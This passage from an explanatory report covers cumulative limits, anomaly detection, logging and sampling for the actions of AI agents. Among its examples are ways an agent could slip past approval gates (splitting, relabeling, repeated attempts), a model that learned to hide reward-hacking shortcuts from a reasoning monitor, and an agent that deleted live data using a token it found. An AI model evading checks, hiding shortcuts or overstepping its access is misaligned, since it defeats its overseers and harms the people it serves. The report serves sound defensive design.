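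ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The proof is short when the noise in each answer is independent. The probability of a series of results is the product of the separate probabilities, so the factors multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The theorem also holds if somebody chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Fifty answers with an ε of 0.1 each can add up to a total ε of 5, which raises the factor from about 1.11 for one answer to as much as 148 for all fifty. A data owner who sets a total budget of 1 can publish only ten such answers.

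Adding up individual privacy losses can overstate the total. For 1,000 answers with a privacy loss of 0.01 each, the basic theorem gives a total of 10. The advanced composition theorem gives about 1.6 if the owner accepts a chance of roughly one in 100,000 that the loss exceeds this limit. The total is lower because random gains and losses in privacy partly cancel out. An agent's mistakes often have a common cause, so it would be unwise to assume that they also cancel out.

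A privacy budget works because each answer has a proven maximum privacy loss and a theorem gives the loss for any combination of answers. Each refund also has a known maximum cost, and refunds add up exactly. For most other actions, somebody has to estimate how much of the budget each one uses, and an action estimated at zero never uses it up. The agent that copied the customer list and later opened the folder would have used none of its budget. Budgets are therefore most useful for things that software can count, such as money, deleted records, messages to customers or files read from a private folder.

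### Detecting a change with CUSUM

A budget limits the total but responds slowly when an agent's behavior suddenly gets worse. Factories have long used a statistic called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to detect small but persistent changes in production:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the size of action t, and k is an allowance for normal behavior. S starts at 0, rises when an action is larger than k, and falls when it is smaller, but never drops below 0. The alarm goes off when S reaches h.

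Suppose refunds normally average $20, and the company wants to know if the average rises to $30. A common choice for k is the midpoint, $25, and the company sets h at $60. None of the ten invented refunds below exceeds the $50 threshold for a single action.

| Action | Refund | Running total | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 2 | $15 | $35 | 0 |
| 3 | $30 | $65 | 5 |
| 4 | $10 | $75 | 0 |
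| 5 | $35 | $110 | 10 |
| 6 | $40 | $150 | 25 |
| 7 | $30 | $180 | 30 |
| 8 | $45 | $225 | 50 |
| 9 | $40 | $265 | **65** |
| 10 | $35 | $300 | 75 |

The alarm goes off at the ninth refund, when the agent has spent only $265. S soon falls back after one large refund among small ones, such as the third, but a run of moderately large refunds keeps raising it. A higher h would cause fewer false alarms but delay the real ones. If refunds average $30, S grows by about $5 per refund, so an alarm would take roughly 12 refunds with h at $60 and 24 with h at $120.

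CUSUM also limits the total, though loosely. Since S grows by at least x − k with each action, N actions without an alarm must add up to less than N × k + h. For 1,000 refunds, that is $25,060, about half of N × τ. An agent that refunded exactly $25 every time would keep S at 0 and pay out $25,000 without an alarm. The company needs a budget to catch that agent and CUSUM to react quickly to a change. It should also keep k fixed until somebody decides that a higher level is acceptable. If the software recalculated k from last month's refunds, a slow increase in refunds would raise k too, and CUSUM could miss the increase.

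### What to count together

Both tools need a time period. A daily budget of $500 that resets at midnight lets a task that runs past midnight spend $1,000 within a few minutes. A rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours, prevents this but still allows $15,000 over 30 days. As with the access keys, a limit over a short period works better when combined with one over a longer period, for instance $500 a day and $3,000 a month.

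Deciding which actions to count together is harder. The EU's incident rules group incidents by root cause, but people often learn the cause of an agent's mistakes only after investigating. A gate has to group actions by something visible in the action itself, such as the tool, the account that pays or the person affected. Parfit's torturers show why grouping by the person affected matters. A limit on how often each torturer may act would stop those who turn one victim's switch a thousand times, but not the Harmless Torturers, who each press a button only once. A limit on how much each victim receives would stop both. Similarly, if ten agents each charge the same customer a $50 fee, no agent has done anything unusual, but the customer has lost $500.

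For the same reason, the counter should usually be attached to the resource, not the agent. If it starts at zero in every session, an agent that runs 20 sessions has 20 budgets. If each helper agent gets its own counter, an agent can increase its allowance by delegating work, even if it isn't trying to avoid the limit. A counter attached to the company's payment account covers every session and every agent that uses the account. In the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank similarly asked the authority whether Article 16's limits apply to a whole account or separately to each person authorized to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count together.

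The last choice is when to reset the counter. Under the EU's payment rules, it resets only when the customer authenticates, no matter how much time has passed. Authentication is evidence that the right person is present, but not that they have looked at the earlier payments. Someone could approve one more €30 purchase without realizing that a thief had made the last three. An agent's gate can do better by listing every action since the last reset and asking the reviewer to approve the total. A tired reviewer may still approve the list without reading it, but will get far fewer requests than if every action needed approval.

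### Long tasks that are legitimate

The main objection to cumulative limits is that they hinder agents doing a lot of useful work. This is true of limits that are the same for every task, because a total doesn't show whether a large job was wanted or a mistake. An agent that has to rename 5,000 files would hit a limit of 100 changes about 50 times, and users would soon raise the limit or remove it.

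One solution is to approve the total size of a job in advance. The EU's payment regulation already lets a customer authenticate once for a batch of online payments, but the approval is valid only for that total amount and those recipients. A company that recalls a product could likewise approve $20,000 in refunds to 1,000 named customers. Those refunds would come out of the recall budget, and a refund to anyone else would count against the agent's ordinary budget. Approval in advance also avoids stopping an agent halfway through a job that is dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a database. The gate can reserve the whole amount before the job starts, much as a hotel holds a sum on a guest's card.

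Reversible work doesn't need the same limit. If the 5,000 renamed files are in staging, the agent can finish and ask for one review of the net change before anything becomes final. The gate should count the renames against the budget only when somebody commits them.

An agent can also keep working after it reaches a limit. At half the budget, a classifier could examine the whole series of actions instead of just the latest one. At the full budget, the agent could hold further refunds for a person to review while it continued to answer customers' questions.

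Open-ended work that nobody can approve in advance will still need some interruptions. If an agent issues 1,000 refunds averaging $20, a budget of $5,000 between reviews requires about four reviews, instead of 1,000 if every refund needed approval. Halving the budget would double the number of reviews and halve the most the company could lose between them. The company can set the budget at the most it could stand to lose before anybody looked, which is also what it was trying to determine when it set the $50 limit.

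## How a known threshold is exploited

The agent that sent 1,000 mistaken refunds of $50 stayed under its limit by accident. It had misread the returns policy and would have sent the same amounts if the limit had been $500. In exploitation, the threshold shapes the behavior. If the company lowers the limit to $40 and the refunds drop from $49 to $39, something is adjusting the amounts to stay under the limit.

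A person or an agent that knows about a threshold can deliberately act to stay below it. A threshold can also be exploited without anyone planning it, through selection, in which a system shifts toward actions that aren't blocked because only those succeed. Suppose a coding agent can change a setting either with a command, which a gate blocks half the time, or by editing a file that the gate doesn't check. At first it uses both equally often. Its developers then train each new version to imitate the successful runs of the last one. Edits make up two-thirds of the successful runs in the first round and eight-ninths by the third, even if no version of the agent knows the gate exists.

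### Four ways past a threshold

Whether by evasion or by selection, an action can get past a gate in four ways. With a $50 limit on refunds, they might look like this:

- Splitting the action: a $200 refund goes out as five refunds of $40.
- Relabeling it into an exempt category: the refund becomes a "goodwill credit", which needs no approval.
- Lowering the measured score but not the effect: the customer gets a $49 refund and a free product worth $151, and the gate counts only the refund.
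- Wearing down the reviewer: the same request comes back until somebody approves it.

The best evidence about all four comes from people, because banks, governments and companies have worked with known thresholds for decades.

### Cash deposits below $10,000

US banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, notes an exception for "exempt persons", who can include businesses that meet certain criteria. The exception avoids many reports about ordinary business customers, but it could also let someone avoid a report by relabeling their cash as an exempt business's and passing it through that business's account. Auto mode's exemption for edits to project files has the same weakness.

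The obvious way to avoid a report is to split the deposit. *Aggregation*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports, considered a customer who wired cash to the same person through two outlets of one company on the same day. Neither outlet knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both, so the rule applied.

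The daily total still leaves a gap. *Administrative Ruling 88-1*, reprinted in *Appendix A to Part 103* (1988), describes a customer who came to a bank every day and bought between $9,000 and $9,900 in cashier's checks with cash, trying to use a different teller each time. The bank didn't have to file a cash report, even though the customer could have bought up to $49,500 of checks in a five-day week. A weekly total would narrow this gap, but a shop that deposited $3,000 a day would then exceed $10,000 on the fourth day of every week.

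Congress dealt with the gap by making structuring a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who splits up transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. FFIEC's definition for bank examiners covers transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

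A bank can therefore tell whether it must file a report by adding up amounts, but whether the deposits are a crime depends on the customer's purpose. Daily deposits of $9,500 are legal for a restaurant that takes in that much cash, but a crime for someone splitting $95,000 to avoid a report. Because the amounts are the same, investigators need other evidence, such as the customer's habit of changing tellers.

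The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. The Senate Banking Committee (2025) noted that it had not been adjusted since the law began. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025), a Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and require adjustments for inflation every five years. A higher threshold would reduce reports on ordinary customers, but people who now keep their deposits just under $10,000 could keep them just under $30,000 instead.

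### Contracts and earnings just short of the line

Governments often require open competition only for contracts above a certain value. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that introduced value limits and let officials choose which firms could bid on contracts expected to fall below them. They compared contract values before and after the reform and found that contracts bunched just below the limits afterward. This manipulation was associated with a roughly threefold increase in the probability that the contract went to a firm with anonymous owners.

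A firm can hide its owners for reasons other than corruption, and some officials may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork of an open competition. But that motive would do little to explain why the kind of firm that won also changed. The limits were easy to exploit because they depended on an estimate the officials could influence. A gate has the same problem if it relies on an agent's own estimate of how many records a command will change.

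The SEC's staff warned that managers can similarly exploit the materiality threshold in accounting by misstating earnings by an amount just below it. With a threshold of 5% and a true profit of $10 million, managers could report any profit between $9.5 million and $10.5 million and call the difference immaterial. The allowance is meant for honest errors, but these managers would be using it deliberately. *Earnings Management and the Abuse of Materiality* (Grant, DePree and Grant, 2000) quotes Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, on companies that say such errors are too small to matter: "why do they work so hard to create these errors?"

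A threshold can also fail after a reviewer has noticed the problem. Grant and colleagues describe the chemical company W. R. Grace, which the SEC sued in 1998. In good periods, its medical-care unit reported enough profit to meet its growth target and hid the rest in a reserve, which it used to raise reported profits in lean periods. The auditors identified the reserve in a 1991 memo, when it was expected to reach $23 million by year-end, and proposed reversing it. When management refused, the auditors applied a lenient materiality standard and approved the accounts.

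### Finding a cluster below the threshold

Bunching is often visible in a simple count. If nobody is adjusting actions to fit a threshold, there should be about as many just below it as just above it. Suppose a gate sends every action with a risk score of 70 or higher to a reviewer. These are invented counts for one month, with each block standing for about ten actions:

| Risk score | Actions | |
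|---|---|---|
| 60–61 | 124 | ████████████ |
| 62–63 | 118 | ████████████ |
| 64–65 | 112 | ███████████ |
| 66–67 | 106 | ███████████ |
| 68–69 | **152** | ███████████████ |
| 70–71 | **42** | ████ |
| 72–73 | 88 | █████████ |
| 74–75 | 82 | ████████ |

Away from the threshold, the counts follow a steady trend, which predicts 100 actions at 68–69 and 94 at 70–71. The actual counts are 152 and 42, as if 52 actions had moved from just above the threshold to just below it. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, since random variation would normally change the count at 70–71 by only about ten.

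McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*, turned this comparison into a formal test. The test sorts the data into narrow bins, none of which crosses the threshold, and fits a smooth curve to each side separately. It then compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Without bunching, θ should be close to 0. The two rows next to the threshold give a rough value of ln(42/152), or about −1.3. To check whether chance could explain this value, the test compares θ with its standard error, which measures how much θ would vary from sample to sample.

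A significant result doesn't show who is exploiting the threshold. About 100 of the 152 actions at 68–69 would have been there anyway, so treating all 152 as suspicious would be wrong for about two-thirds of them.

Bunching near a threshold may also have an innocent cause. McCrary found a large jump in votes in the US House of Representatives, where bills that narrowly pass far outnumber bills that narrowly fail. Leaders who count their supporters before calling a vote could produce this without any wrongdoing. Similarly, an agent that reduces a planned deletion from 110 files to 90 because of a 100-file limit has reduced the risk a little, which is part of the limit's purpose. A language model that assigns risk scores may also favor round numbers, such as exactly 70, which would add actions just above the threshold and could hide bunching below it. Comparing the counts with those from before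 the threshold existed, as in the Czech study, helps separate such habits from a response to the threshold.

The test can also miss exploitation completely. Someone who splits $95,000 into deposits of $3,000 leaves no cluster near $10,000, and an action in an exempt category may have no score. If some people push scores below the threshold while others push them above it, the two movements can cancel out. The test needs many actions close to the threshold, which a company with a few dozen risky actions a month won't have.

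### Google's penalty on written reasoning

The clearest AI example comes from training rather than a gate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The model began to mention shortcuts less, but it didn't stop taking them.

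Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the growth in shortcuts, the model would have taken 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behavior got worse.

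Selection is enough to explain the drop in mentions of shortcuts. Training favored reasoning that avoided the penalty, and the model could avoid it just as effectively by not mentioning a shortcut as by not taking one. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

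Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

A gate can create the same pressure if developers reward an agent for runs that finish without a denial. The agent may learn to avoid dangerous actions, or only those the gate detects, and the denial rate would fall in either case. To tell which happened, developers need to check separately what the agent's actions did and keep the results out of training.

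### Repeated attempts

Asking again can work on a classifier as well as on a tired reviewer, because every new attempt is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a dangerous action has a 17% chance of passing, which is the miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions in auto mode. If an agent tries three times and the results are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is:

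1 − (1 − 0.17)³ = 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

To keep the total at 17% over three attempts, the gate would need a miss rate of about 6% on each.

In practice, the attempts are unlikely to be independent. A classifier will usually return the same result for an identical command, and if it always did, repeating the command three times would be no more likely to succeed than trying it once. But an agent that changes its approach after learning why the gate blocked it might have a better than 43% chance of getting through. Changing its approach isn't necessarily evasion, because an agent also needs the reason for a denial to find a safer way to do its job.

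Denial limits, such as those in Claude Code and Codex, cap attempts without banning them. A gate could also compare each new attempt with the ones it has blocked. If the new action would have the same effect on the same target, the earlier denial should stand until a person overrules it. If the agent switches from deleting a folder to moving it somewhere recoverable, the gate can treat that as a new request.

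### What the responses cost honest users

Anyone who designs a response to exploitation has to consider legitimate users. A support desk manager needs to know which refunds will go through, and a programmer who leaves an agent working overnight needs to know what will stop it.

Aggregation is the easiest response for users to predict, because they can add up their own totals. It removes most of the benefit of splitting if the gate can link the split actions. It burdens people who make many small, legitimate transactions, such as a shop that deposits $3,000 a day. It doesn't prevent relabeling, because actions relabeled as exempt aren't counted in the total.

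Rules about intent can cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but they are harder for honest users to follow. The restaurant owner who deposits $9,500 a day may have to explain the pattern despite having done nothing wrong. Such rules also work poorly on agents. The threat of prison may deter a person from splitting a deposit, but not software, and selection can produce the same pattern without intent. The rules make more sense for the people who use agents. An employee who tells an agent to divide a $2,000 purchase into five to avoid an approval is doing much the same thing as a bank customer who splits a deposit, and a company can forbid that.

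A secret threshold makes deliberate evasion harder, but it leaves honest users unsure where the limit is. It is also weak against selection, which depends only on which actions pass, whether or not anyone knows the rule. A varying threshold has a more limited effect. Suppose the refund limit changes at random between $40 and $60 for each request. A $49 refund would now need approval about 45% of the time, but anyone could still be sure of avoiding approval by staying below $40. Two customers with identical $50 claims could also get different treatment, and the support desk couldn't explain why.

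Random checks below a published threshold seem a better compromise. Suppose a gate randomly sends 2% of refunds under $50 to review. If somebody splits a large payment into 50 such refunds, there is a 64% chance that at least one is reviewed, and about a 40% chance of discovery if the reviewer recognizes only half of the bad ones. Both chances rise with the number of refunds. A single disguised action has only a 2% chance of being reviewed, so random checks can't replace a gate for severe and irreversible harm.

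Auditors use a similar combination. Their thresholds follow known standards, but ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, requires them to make some procedures unpredictable. For honest users of an agent, a 2% rate would add about six checks to a task of 300 actions, which is too many if the agent has to wait for each one. When an action is reversible, as most small refunds to regular customers are, the check can come afterward.

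## What to record, and how to estimate what the gate missed

Estimating what a gate missed requires a recording threshold far below the gating threshold. For example, a reviewer can check a random 2% of small refunds the next day only if the system recorded all of them, including those that nobody thought important at the time.

### Why the recording threshold should be low

People often can't tell in advance which actions will matter. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of a draft international standard on logging by AI systems, acknowledges in its introduction that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that the answer can change later. When the PocketOS agent opened the file that contained the token, the read looked like any other, and it became important only when the agent used the token.

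The record also has to include small actions, or nobody can add them up or draw a fair sample of them. In OpenAI's illustration of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran without review. If the record held only the other 720, nobody could check whether the sandbox boundary was in the right place.

### The case against recording everything

The US government has tried very broad logging. In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *M-21-31*, a memo meant to help federal agencies investigate and repair cyber incidents. GuidePoint Security's blog post *OMB M-26-14* describes more than forty pages of required log categories. Agencies had to keep the logs in active storage for 12 months, then in cold storage, which is slower to search, for another 18. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), Congress's auditors found that 20 of 23 agencies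 missed the deadline for the memo's top logging level, citing staff shortages and technical problems.

OMB withdrew the memo on 22 May 2026. OMB director Russell Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

Agents could produce similar quantities. Suppose a company's agents take three million actions a day. A 2-kilobyte entry for each would fill 6 gigabytes a day. Recording everything the agents read and wrote, at an average of 100 kilobytes per action, would add 300 gigabytes a day, or about 110 terabytes a year.

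A log that contains the full text of every file may be harder to search than to pay for. A search for "delete" will return every program that uses the word, mixed in with the one deletion that mattered. The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* tells departments to find a balance, because every operating system, application and network device already writes logs.

The other objection is privacy. A complete log of an agent's work contains what employees asked it to do and whatever it read about customers, so the log becomes a target for thieves and a way to monitor staff.

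A good compromise is to write a short entry for every tool call and keep full details only for some, such as those that the gate checked or that changed something outside staging, sent data out or used a credential. A thousand identical status checks can share one entry with a count. The log can keep a hash of a file, which is a short code computed from the contents, instead of the contents themselves. An investigator who has the file can then confirm that it is the version the agent read. A hash does little to hide something short, such as a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

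The full details can also be kept for less time than the short entries. Vought's memo makes a related distinction, requiring agencies to keep logs searchable (ready for immediate use) for six months and retrievable (usable after some preparation) for a year.

### What a useful record contains

The table shows how a record of the PocketOS deletion might have looked.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
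| Time and order | 24 April 2026, to the second, with a link to the previous action | Reconstructing what led to the deletion |
| Identity | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, and the employee it worked for | Finding other actions by the same agent or model |
| Task and session | One identifier for the whole task, which helper agents inherit | Adding up small actions |
| Action | A web request containing "volumeDelete" | Seeing what the agent tried to do |
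| Target | The volume's identifier, marked as live | Adding up effects on one resource |
| Credential | The token's label and where the agent found it, but not the token | Tracing how the agent got access |
| Authorization | A routine task in staging, with no approval for a deletion | Judging whether the action was within scope |
| Gate decision | Allowed, with no check | Finding out why the gate missed it |
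| Observed effect | The live data and its backups are gone | Comparing the result with the request |
| Size | The number of records, or an amount of money | Setting budgets and drawing samples |

The harness or the affected service should record each action's target and effect. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and a record that relied on the agent would have repeated the mistake. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log. Under Vought's memo, agencies at the two highest levels of its scale are expected to encrypt their logs, and the lower of these levels also requires regular hashing, which reveals later changes.

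Besides whether an action was allowed or blocked, the record should show whether a rule, an exemption, a classifier or a person made the decision, and which version of the threshold applied. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode, they found from their logs that file edits had run without any call to the classifier. Agents had often made these edits because the usual command for the job was missing. If the logs had recorded only "allowed", the edits would have looked like classifier errors.

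Each record needs a session identifier, which is easy to leave out and hard to reconstruct later, as Anthropic found in its study of nearly a million tool calls. It also needs a target field, because small actions on one resource can be spread over many sessions.

### What laws and standards require

SP 800-53, NIST's main catalog of security controls, which US federal agencies follow, has separate controls for which events to log and what to record about each. Under AU-2, each organization chooses the events, but must explain why they are adequate for investigating incidents and review the choice regularly. AU-3 covers the contents of a record: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved. These facts cover much of the table, but not what the user had authorized or why a gate allowed the action.

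Vought's memo is a little more specific about events. Agencies must collect logs that support 11 activities, including identifying who performed an operation, which data somebody accessed, changed or destroyed, and which actions changed privileges. This would cover many consequential actions by agents, since gaining new privileges counts even if nothing else changes. The memo discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for the people who monitor logs, but has no separate requirements for agents. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes the technical guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in August 2026 to follow the memo. The guidance's main test is whether an agency can use its logs to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterward.

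The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most coding agents fall outside this category unless someone uses them for such a purpose. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events are those relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation.

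appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. That is nearly right. Article 12 does set a minimum for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for an agent that sends emails or issues refunds.

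Two other articles set minimum periods for keeping the logs. Article 19, which Holistic AI reproduces on its website, requires companies that provide high-risk systems to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use these systems and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. Data protection law can override both minimums.

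None of these three articles applies yet. An amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, which fall under the safety laws in Annex I

Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

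Technical standards may eventually specify what to record in more detail. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists three kinds of events that should trigger logging: events from operation, such as software errors and user requests; events from automated monitoring, such as attacks and unusual inputs; and events from human oversight. The draft has no heading specifically for an agent's tool calls, though some calls would presumably count as outcomes of a user's request. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the standard had reached its final draft but was not finished. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, list June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition.

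A companion standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is meant to connect this work to the AI Act, so that companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with Article 12. It entered public consultation in May 2026, and publication is listed for May 2027. According to VDE, the German engineering association, the draft relies on a company's own risk management to identify which events to record.

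Guidance written for agents is more concrete, though it isn't binding. An entry in MITRE's ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends logging an agent's intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and identity (reproduced in Prompt Risk DB). Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* calls for all agent interactions to go in a central log. Such a log would provide a complete list to sample from, but copying the full contents of every interaction could repeat the problems that led OMB to withdraw its earlier memo. Companies still have to choose their own recording threshold, and NIST's requirement to write down the reasons is worth following even where it isn't mandatory.

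### Why blocked actions can't reveal the miss rate

A company that reviews everything its gate blocked can calculate how many of the blocks were justified. It can't calculate the miss rate, because the missed actions aren't in that pile. Recall the invented gate that stopped 244 actions, 45 of them dangerous. Those 244 would look exactly the same in all three of these cases:

| Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed | Miss rate |
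|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 45 | 405 | 90% |

A change in the number of blocks is just as hard to interpret. If justified blocks fall from 45 a month to 20, the agent may have become more careful or the gate may have become worse at detecting danger. Complaints and incident reports help, but they cover only harm that somebody noticed. To find the rest, the company has to look at actions the gate allowed, including those exempt from checking.

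### The rule of three

Suppose a reviewer examines a random sample of n allowed actions and finds no harm. If a share p of all allowed actions were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean actions, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 1%. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. If the reviewer finds one harmful action, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to 6.3/n.

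The invented gate allowed 9,756 actions, so a limit of 1% still leaves room for about 98 misses. Since the gate stopped only 45 dangerous actions, it could have missed as many as 68% of all the dangerous ones. To show with 95% confidence that there were fewer than five misses, a reviewer would have to examine about 4,400 randomly chosen allowed actions and find no dangerous ones. A small random sample is therefore useful for detecting a gate that fails often, but not for showing that failures are very rare.

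The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every harmful action. If the reviewer recognizes only half, 300 clean reviews give a limit of 2% instead of 1%. Another assumption is that the actions are independent. Three hundred actions from one long session may all reflect the same misunderstanding, or all be free of it, so they are much weaker evidence than one action from each of 300 sessions. Ji and colleagues allowed for this in AmPermBench by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions when they calculated the uncertainty in their results.

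A reviewer can find more misses with the same effort by checking more of the actions where misses are likely. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the first stage flagged and the second stage then cleared about 810 of every 10,000 real calls. About three-fifths of the missed overeager actions had also been flagged and then cleared. If these proportions hold in everyday use, misses are more than 15 times as common in this group as among the other allowed actions.

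The reviewer then has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the second stage cleared 800 actions and another 9,000 were never flagged. The reviewer samples 200 from each group and finds two harmful actions among the cleared ones and none among the unflagged ones. The best estimate is eight misses, because 1% of 800 is eight. Treating the 400 as one random sample would give 49. The unflagged group still matters, because finding no harmful actions in a sample of 200 is consistent with up to 135 misses among 9,000.

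### Sampling by amount

Counting actions gives a $5 refund the same weight as a $5,000 payment. Auditors often use monetary unit sampling instead, in which they select individual dollars and then examine the transactions those dollars belong to.

Take the company from the materiality example, whose agents pay its suppliers. Its working limit for losses, the equivalent of an auditor's performance materiality, is $60,000. In one month the agents made $1,000,000 of payments that were too small to need approval. The sampling interval is the tolerable loss divided by the 3 from the rule of three:

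interval = $60,000 / 3 = $20,000

sample size = $1,000,000 / $20,000 = 50

If none of the 50 selected dollars belongs to a mistaken payment, we can be 95% confident that the share of dollars lost is below about 3/50, or 6%, which is $60,000 of the $1,000,000.

To draw the sample, the reviewer lists the payments with a running total and picks a random starting point within the first $20,000. If the starting point is $7,000, the reviewer selects the 7,000th dollar, the 27,000th, the 47,000th and so on.

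| Payment | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4,000 | |
| $6,500 | $10,500 | **7,000** |
| $1,500 | $12,000 | |
| $22,000 | $34,000 | **27,000** |
| $9,000 | $43,000 | |
| $5,000 | $48,000 | **47,000** |

Any payment of at least $20,000 is certain to be selected. A $5,000 payment has a 25% chance, and a $50 payment has a 0.25% chance. Splitting a $20,000 payment into five of $4,000 doesn't change the expected number of selections, which is one either way. The session identifier is also useful here, because a reviewer who sees only one of the five may not realize that it belongs with the others.

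When a selected payment turns out to be wrong, the reviewer projects the error onto the whole interval. If the agent paid $6,500 instead of $5,200, the error is 20% of the payment, so the projected loss is 20% of $20,000, or $4,000. The upper limit rises by more than that, to about $67,000, because one error suggests there may be others. This is over the $60,000 limit, so the company should examine more payments or require approval for smaller ones. For this reason, an auditor who expects a few errors starts with a larger sample. For a payment above $20,000, the reviewer counts the actual error without projecting it, since every payment of that size is in the sample.

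The method assumes that no action can lose more than its recorded value. This is reasonable for a payment because, apart from side effects such as a late fee, the company can't lose more than it paid. The assumption fails for many other actions. The PocketOS deletion had no price, so its recorded value would have been $0 and the sample could never have included it. A script that somebody valued at $500 would have a 2.5% chance of selection, even if it destroyed data worth $50,000. If the reviewer found it, the error would be 100 times the recorded value. Projecting that onto the interval would give an estimated loss of $2 million, twice the total of all the payments.

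Companies should use monetary unit sampling for payments, refunds and purchases, and sample other actions by count. They could also give an action a value based on its worst plausible loss, such as the number of records it can reach times the cost of replacing one. An action whose potential loss has no credible upper limit needs a gate, because finding the loss in a sample a month later doesn't prevent it.

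### How uncertain a small test set is

The alternative to sampling is to run the gate on actions already known to be dangerous. This measures the miss rate directly, but such test sets are often small. Anthropic says its set of real overeager actions has only 52 cases because, for each one, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to capture and label the attempt.

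The gate missed about nine of the 52 dangerous actions, or 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate on actions of this kind is roughly 9% to 30%. The estimated false-alarm rate, 0.4%, is far more precise because harmless calls are easy to collect. With 10,000 of them, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

Four times as many cases would roughly halve the range. If the gate missed 36 of 208, the range would be about 13% to 23%. With only 52 cases, it is also hard to tell whether a new version is better. Missing five instead of nine would cut the measured miss rate almost in half, but chance could easily produce that difference. These ranges account only for chance in which cases were sampled. A larger set wouldn't help if its cases were all easier than the ones the gate handles in practice.

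### Planted cases

A company can add to its sample of dangerous actions by planting some. Anthropic's vendor did this once to test people, but planting works better as a routine. Every month, somebody inserts a few known dangerous actions among the real ones and counts how many the gate stops. The harness discards each planted action after the gate's decision, so it never runs, and marks it in the log to keep it from counting toward any budget.

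If the gate stops all of 30 planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate for cases like these below about 10%. This takes far less work than examining thousands of allowed actions. The cases should include subtle ones, such as a job whose name differs by one character from the user's own, and each should have a harmless near-copy to reveal false alarms. They should also enter the system where real actions do, because cases sent straight to the classifier can't reveal that file edits never reach it.

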